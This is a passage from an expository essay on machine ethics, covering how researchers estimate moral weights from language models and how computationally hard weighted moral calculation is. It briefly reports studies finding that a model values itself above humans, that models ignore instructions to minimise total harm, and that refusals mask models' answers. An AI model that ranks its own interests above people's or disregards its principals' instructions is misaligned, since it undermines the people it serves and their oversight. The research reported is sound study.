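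Users can inspect all of METHAD's weights, which is an advantage over most machine learning. But with 54 connections and about 46 original cases in each training set, different sets of weights could probably fit the data equally well, even with the added variations. A single weight therefore may not show how much importance ethicists give to autonomy. Meier thinks that clinical use would require much higher agreement, and that people should keep making the decisions for now.

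### Estimating weights from language models

Researchers now apply similar methods to language models, where the choices are cheap to collect. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they preferred. The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and looked for the values that best fitted this formula:

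Probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the input is 0.6 and the model should choose x about 73 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have coherent values, some of them alarming, such as a model valuing itself above humans. A utility function needs a ranking without cycles, but a model could rank outcomes consistently and still have terrible priorities.

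In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether such values stay the same when a model is doing a task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices, including preferences between countries and between 50 outcomes, from two versions of Llama and one each of Qwen, Mistral and Claude. Each model made the choices with no context, or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. After a shift of that size, a model that had treated ten lives in one place as equal to ten in another could treat them as equal to about 25. A weighted sum depends on these ratios, so a developer could not safely take weights from one context and use them in another.

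*CORDA* (2026) compares models' choices with several explicit orderings of moral priorities. Without instructions about priorities, nine out of ten models behaved most like an agent who puts avoiding direct harm above minimising total harm. They let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient, as most people think a surgeon should. But when told to minimise total harm, the models often ignored the instruction if following it required causing harm directly. *CORDA* suggests that safety training taught the models which outputs score badly. If so, a heavy weight on harm may partly reflect reluctance to write certain sentences, much as GPT-4o's refusals hid its utilitarian answers in Himmelreich's study.

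Whether models weigh moral considerations as people do depends on the test. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match human preferences in Moral Machine dilemmas more closely, following a power law. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that people rely on several separate moral foundations. He found that models differed from each other and from a representative human sample, and that the differences grew as models became more capable. The two results are compatible, because a model could agree with people about whom a car should spare and disagree about, say, the importance of authority. The Moral Machine's visitors also preferred to spare people of high status, so matching their preferences includes matching that one.

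*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to testing justification. Its criteria include whether a model's answer assigns weights or priorities to the relevant considerations and whether it reasonably explains how they combine, so it gives credit for a defense of the weights as well as for the weights themselves. But Meier notes that a chatbot's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A model could write that harm counts twice as much as benefit while its choices fit a ratio of ten to one. Its argument for two to one might still be a good one, and a reader could judge that argument without knowing the model's choices.

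## Can the calculation be carried out?

Even if the host has found the right weight for every duty and a common unit for everyone's feelings, someone still has to fill in the table and add up the entries. The addition is quick, but filling in the table can take more time than anyone has.

A weighted sum takes one multiplication for each combination of act, person and duty. The late party, with two acts, three people and Ross's seven duties, takes 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 multiplications. A government comparing 1,000 policies for a million people would need seven billion, which a computer that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in seven seconds. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, makes a similar count for an agent that scores acts on several values. The number of steps grows with the number of acts times the number of values.

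This count assumes an "oracle" that reports the consequences of any act on request. JEREMY instead relies on its user to list the acts, predict what each would do and find everyone it would affect.

### Thirty yes-or-no decisions

Suppose planning the party involves 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite each of 20 people, serve wine or warn the neighbour. Each decision doubles the number of possible plans, so there are 2^30 of them, or 1,073,741,824. Stenseke makes the same point with a salad bar of 30 ingredients. Someone who took one second to imagine each possible salad would need about 34 years.

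If no decision changes the value of another, the host can avoid this search and make thirty separate checks, saying yes to whatever raises the total. But suppose Cleo and Dan have just divorced, so that inviting either one alone would add 3 units while inviting both would subtract 4. Separate checks would lead the host to invite both, when inviting only one would be better. If any combination of decisions might interact like this, an unexamined plan could always be the best one, so only a complete search guarantees the right answer.

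The order of acts can matter too. Warning the neighbour before the music starts is better than warning them afterwards. Four possible acts give 15 plans if order makes no difference and 64 if it does, not counting the plan of doing nothing. With 30 acts, there are about 7 × 10^32 ordered plans.

A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more decisions in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. At a billion plans a second, a computer gets through 30 decisions in about a second, 50 in 13 days and 60 in 37 years. Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, but that is the time at one plan a second. These speeds assume that valuing a plan takes almost no work. If the computer needs a second to predict what each plan would do, 30 decisions take 34 years.

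At most parties, the values of the plans follow more of a pattern than this. If only pairs of decisions interact, the value of every plan can be calculated from 30 values for single decisions and 435 for pairs. A sensible host would decide about Cleo and Dan first and ignore pairs that are unlikely to interact, such as the wine and the coat rack.

### Which problems are hard, and for whom?

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. Yes-or-no problems of this kind form the class P. For problems in the class NP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, but may not be able to find one quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every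 problem in NP. The class PSPACE includes NP and contains all yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in tractable time. The results about PSPACE need only the weaker assumption that P and PSPACE are different.

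In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel asked how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible under several moral principles. They describe a situation as a list of facts, some with a positive or negative value, and a plan as a series of acts that change the facts. A plan's total value is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end. The checker knows exactly what every act does, so the difficulty comes only from the number of possibilities.

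| Principle | What the checker must consider | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perform no act that is bad in itself | Each act in the plan | Tractable |
| Cause no harm | Every way of leaving out some of the plan's acts | co-NP-complete |
| Neither cause harm nor fail to prevent it | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach the greatest total | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. For a problem in co-NP, a no answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. For example, one can show that a plan causes harm by pointing to acts whose omission would have prevented the harm. But a plan with 30 acts has over a billion combinations of acts that could be left out.

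The proof for utilitarianism shows that it can be hard to tell whether even a simple plan is permissible. In the party example, suppose putting out crisps is worth 1 unit. A distant friend's arrival is worth another unit, but the friend can come only if some complicated sequence of trains, lifts and borrowed keys gets them there. Just putting out crisps is permissible exactly when no such sequence exists. Anyone who could always tell whether that plan was permissible could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and such puzzles are PSPACE-complete.

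Duties therefore make the calculation easier only if they concern acts themselves rather than consequences. Even then, the first row of the table is easy because someone has already labelled each act as good, bad or neutral. Ross's duties of beneficence and non-maleficence depend on consequences. A weighted sum that includes them cannot be easier to calculate in general than net pleasure, because the sum equals net pleasure under one setting of its weights.

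In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) found that consequentialism and deontology, the view that acts are right or wrong by moral rules or duties, belong to equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that on his analysis both take exponential time in the worst case, and note the conflict with the finding that deontology is easy. Each result depends on what counts as following the theory, and reading a label takes much less work than finding out whether an act breaks a duty.

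Reynolds also found hedonism less complex than either. This finding does little to help hedonistic act utilitarians, who are consequentialists too, because their theory requires them to compare everyone's pleasure under every alternative.

### Storing the answers as rules

An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can calculate once and remember the result. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several acts with values between −40 and 40. One program tried every act, then compared all the recorded values each time a situation came up. A second accepted any act with a positive value, which was faster but often missed the best one. A third searched like the first but saved the best act as a rule for that situation. It reached the same results as the first with a twentieth of the resources.

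The saving depends on situations recurring unchanged. In the simulation, the values also stayed fixed, and the programs learned them by trying out acts, which a surgeon deciding whether to kill a visitor can't do.

Rules can also save computing time by using more memory. If 30 yes-or-no features might matter, a separate rule for every combination would again need over a billion entries. With fewer rules, each one must cover many situations, and somebody has to work out whether it gives the right answer in all of them. Stenseke argues that moral rules in general are quick to follow because that work has already been done, by other people, through earlier reasoning or over long experience.

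### Predicting the effects

Lindner and colleagues' checker is given the effects of every act, but the host has to estimate probabilities. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the chances of which others. For example, rain might send the guests indoors, which makes the noise louder, which wakes the neighbour. If 30 yes-or-no events form a simple chain like this, finding the probability of the last one takes roughly 30 × 2², or 120, steps. Stenseke reports that finding an exact probability and approximating it are both NP-hard when the events can depend on each other in any pattern.

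Planning a sequence of decisions is harder still when the agent sees only part of the situation. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the number of decisions is limited. If it is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case, no matter how long it runs.

The list of people can also grow quickly. A neighbour who sleeps badly may be short with three colleagues, each of whom may be short with three more people. After ten steps, the tenth group alone has 3^10, or 59,049, people. Most of the effects will have faded long before then, but the host has to judge where to stop counting.

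Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". That is right if a perfect machine must find exactly the best act, in a reasonable time, in every possible case. Much less follows about ordinary cases, because the results concern the hardest problems of each kind, with no limit on size, and mostly assume that answers must be exact. Stenseke accepts that small problems cause no trouble and that a helpful structure can make large ones manageable. People face the same limits, so the results are no argument for leaving the calculation to people instead of machines.

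### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman's article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), he argues that many acts affect which people come to exist, and that many trivial acts help to bring those acts about. If the party runs late, two guests may share a taxi and eventually have a child. That child will affect other people, and so will any descendants. The host can therefore foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, notes that the relevant consequences may run until the end of history. Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't guide anyone's choices.

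The main reply uses expected value. As far as the host knows, a late party and an early one are each as likely to lead to a great benefactor as to a tyrant. If the unforeseen effects are equally likely to add or subtract a million units, they contribute 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0 to the expected difference, and the late party keeps its lead of 0.1. Greaves (2016) accepts this reply in *Cluelessness* for effects that are simply unforeseeable.

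Unforeseen effects can have an expected total of zero without actually cancelling out. If a million of them each add or subtract 1 unit at random, their total is zero on average but typically about 1,000 in either direction. The foreseeable lead of 0.1 would hardly ever decide which party turned out better. The reply therefore works for utilitarians who define rightness by expected consequences, as the Andersons and Armen did. Those who define it by actual consequences have to admit that the host has almost no idea which act is right.

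Greaves thinks a harder problem remains when people have particular reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad. Suppose a health programme brings 5 units of direct benefit and makes a population grow faster. Growth might lead to more inventions, for a gain of 100 units, or to more conflict, for a loss of 100. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value of the long-run effects is zero. But if the evidence supports any chance of the gain between 0.4 and 0.6, that value could be anything from −20 to 20, and the whole programme's from −15 to 25, so counting the long-run effects as zero would be a guess.

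Derek Shiller questions whether small acts have such lasting effects. In *Chance and the Dissipation of our Acts' Effects* (2021), he argues that if chance events are everywhere, an act's effects probably dissipate soon. Suppose the late party makes certain an event that would otherwise be impossible, and chance halves the difference in probability with each generation. After ten generations, the difference is less than a thousandth. How much this helps depends on how much chance there is in the world, and some acts, such as causing a species' extinction, have effects that chance is unlikely to erase.

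Other defenders accept this ignorance but deny that it refutes the theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. We can't prove that the world is as it seems, but we don't usually conclude that there is no such world, and he thinks consequentialism deserves the same treatment. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's article, adds that we should settle what matters before asking whether we can keep track of it. It would be strange to decide that a famine in 300 years doesn't matter because nobody can predict it. These arguments defend consequentialism well as a criterion of rightness, but they don't help the host choose.

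Theories with several duties face the same problem. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that a duty not to cause harm may forbid almost everything, since nearly any act will lead to harm somewhere. Suppose driving to a party can be expected to cause 1,000 units of unforeseen harm and 1,000 of unforeseen benefit. With equal weights these cancel, but if harm weighs twice as much, the total is −1,000. Staying at home would get the same score if its remote effects counted in the same way. The drive therefore scores worse only if harms that follow from driving count as caused and harms that follow from staying at home count as merely allowed. A follower of Ross could leave out harms that nobody could foresee, but would have to explain why they don't count.

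### A standard that nobody has to compute

Bentham conceded that people need not work through the sum before every moral judgment, and he said the same of legislation and court decisions, where people usually have longer to think. A utilitarian can therefore treat the sum as the criterion of a right act and choose acts in some easier way. Stenseke acknowledges that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all offered their principle as a standard, but asks what the point of a moral theory is if it can't inform decisions.

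Hedonistic act utilitarianism can at least inform decisions about when to calculate, because calculating is itself an act that can reduce enjoyment. Suppose working out the late party's total reduces the host's enjoyment by 0.2 units. If the late party turns out to be 0.1 units better, learning this gains the host at most 0.1, so it would have been better to guess. If the neighbour were recovering from surgery, the answer would be obvious without the sum. Calculation is worthwhile when a lot is at stake and the answer isn't clear.

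The host has to recognise those cases before calculating. Calculating exactly how long to think would itself take time, and dividing thinking time optimally between several problems can be NP-hard. At some point everyone has to rely on a habit or a rough rule. The criterion still applies to that rule, since one rule can lead to more net pleasure than another even if nobody calculates the sum when following it.

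This answer weakens the Andersons' claim that machines may follow the theory better than people do. If the best procedure is usually a set of rules, the fact that the criterion is easy to write as a formula is no reason to have a machine run that formula. Hare's account of two levels of thinking leads to a similar conclusion for people. It also applies to machines, even ones that never favour themselves, because calculating takes time and computing power.

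The claim that the calculation can be carried out is most plausible in narrow settings. A system like EthEl chooses among a few acts for a known patient, and the relevant harms develop within hours. It also makes the same kind of decision many times, so its designers can see when its predictions go wrong. They can also do the calculation before switching the system on, by comparing two reminder rules on the records of 1,000 past days and installing the one with the better total. This gives them time to calculate, and the system only has to follow a simple rule.

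### What better prediction and search change

Better prediction can improve the host's decision even if nothing else changes. The late party is better than stopping at ten only if the neighbour's chance of being disturbed is below 0.55, but JEREMY's user can enter only 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A system with noise measurements and a record of the nights the neighbour complained could estimate that chance more precisely.

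With a 0.5 chance of disturbance, the host's best choice has an expected total of 1.4. If the host knew beforehand, from a perfect forecast, whether the neighbour would wake, the host would stop at ten if so, for a total of 1.3, and carry on if not, for a total of 2.4. These average 1.85, so the forecast raises the expected total by 0.45 units, over four times the original difference between the two acts.

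More search would also correct some recent designs. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' rescue vehicle, which failed to account for John's death, could compare whole routes instead of considering only the next rescue. With ten people to reach, there are 3,628,800 possible orders to visit them in, and a computer could fully evaluate every one. With 20 people, there are about 2.4 × 10^18, which would take 77 years to evaluate at a billion a second. The vehicle would then need a method that finds good routes without evaluating all of them.

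Modern AI is good at finding such methods. Stenseke points to reinforcement learning programs that play Go and the video game Dota 2 better than people, although no program could examine every possible game. But these games have clear scores, and a program can lose repeatedly without hurting anyone. Language models can also help by suggesting options and identifying affected people that a user would have missed. For example, a model might suggest that a host turn the music off at ten and move to the kitchen. Neither reinforcement learning nor a language model guarantees the best plan, and if P and NP are different, no future system will find it quickly in every case of an NP-hard problem.

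Kanwal and colleagues view ethical theories as strategies for agents with limited computing power. This suggests that as machines improve, they can calculate in more situations and need fewer ready-made rules. But progress is slow where difficulty grows exponentially, as it does in both search and prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow very quickly. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate allow only about ten more days of equally good forecasts.

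Accurate prediction also doesn't settle the weights or units. A correct forecast that the noise will keep the neighbour awake for six hours doesn't establish how many units of the host's enjoyment that cancels. Trhlik and colleagues found that the rates at which language models trade one outcome against another change from one writing task to another. A system with such unstable rates could give the host different advice on the same facts, even if it predicted perfectly.

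Machine learning improves predictions by comparing them with what happens. The host can ask the next morning whether the neighbour slept, and a system can learn from thousands of such answers. No such answers are available for the party's effects 300 years from now.
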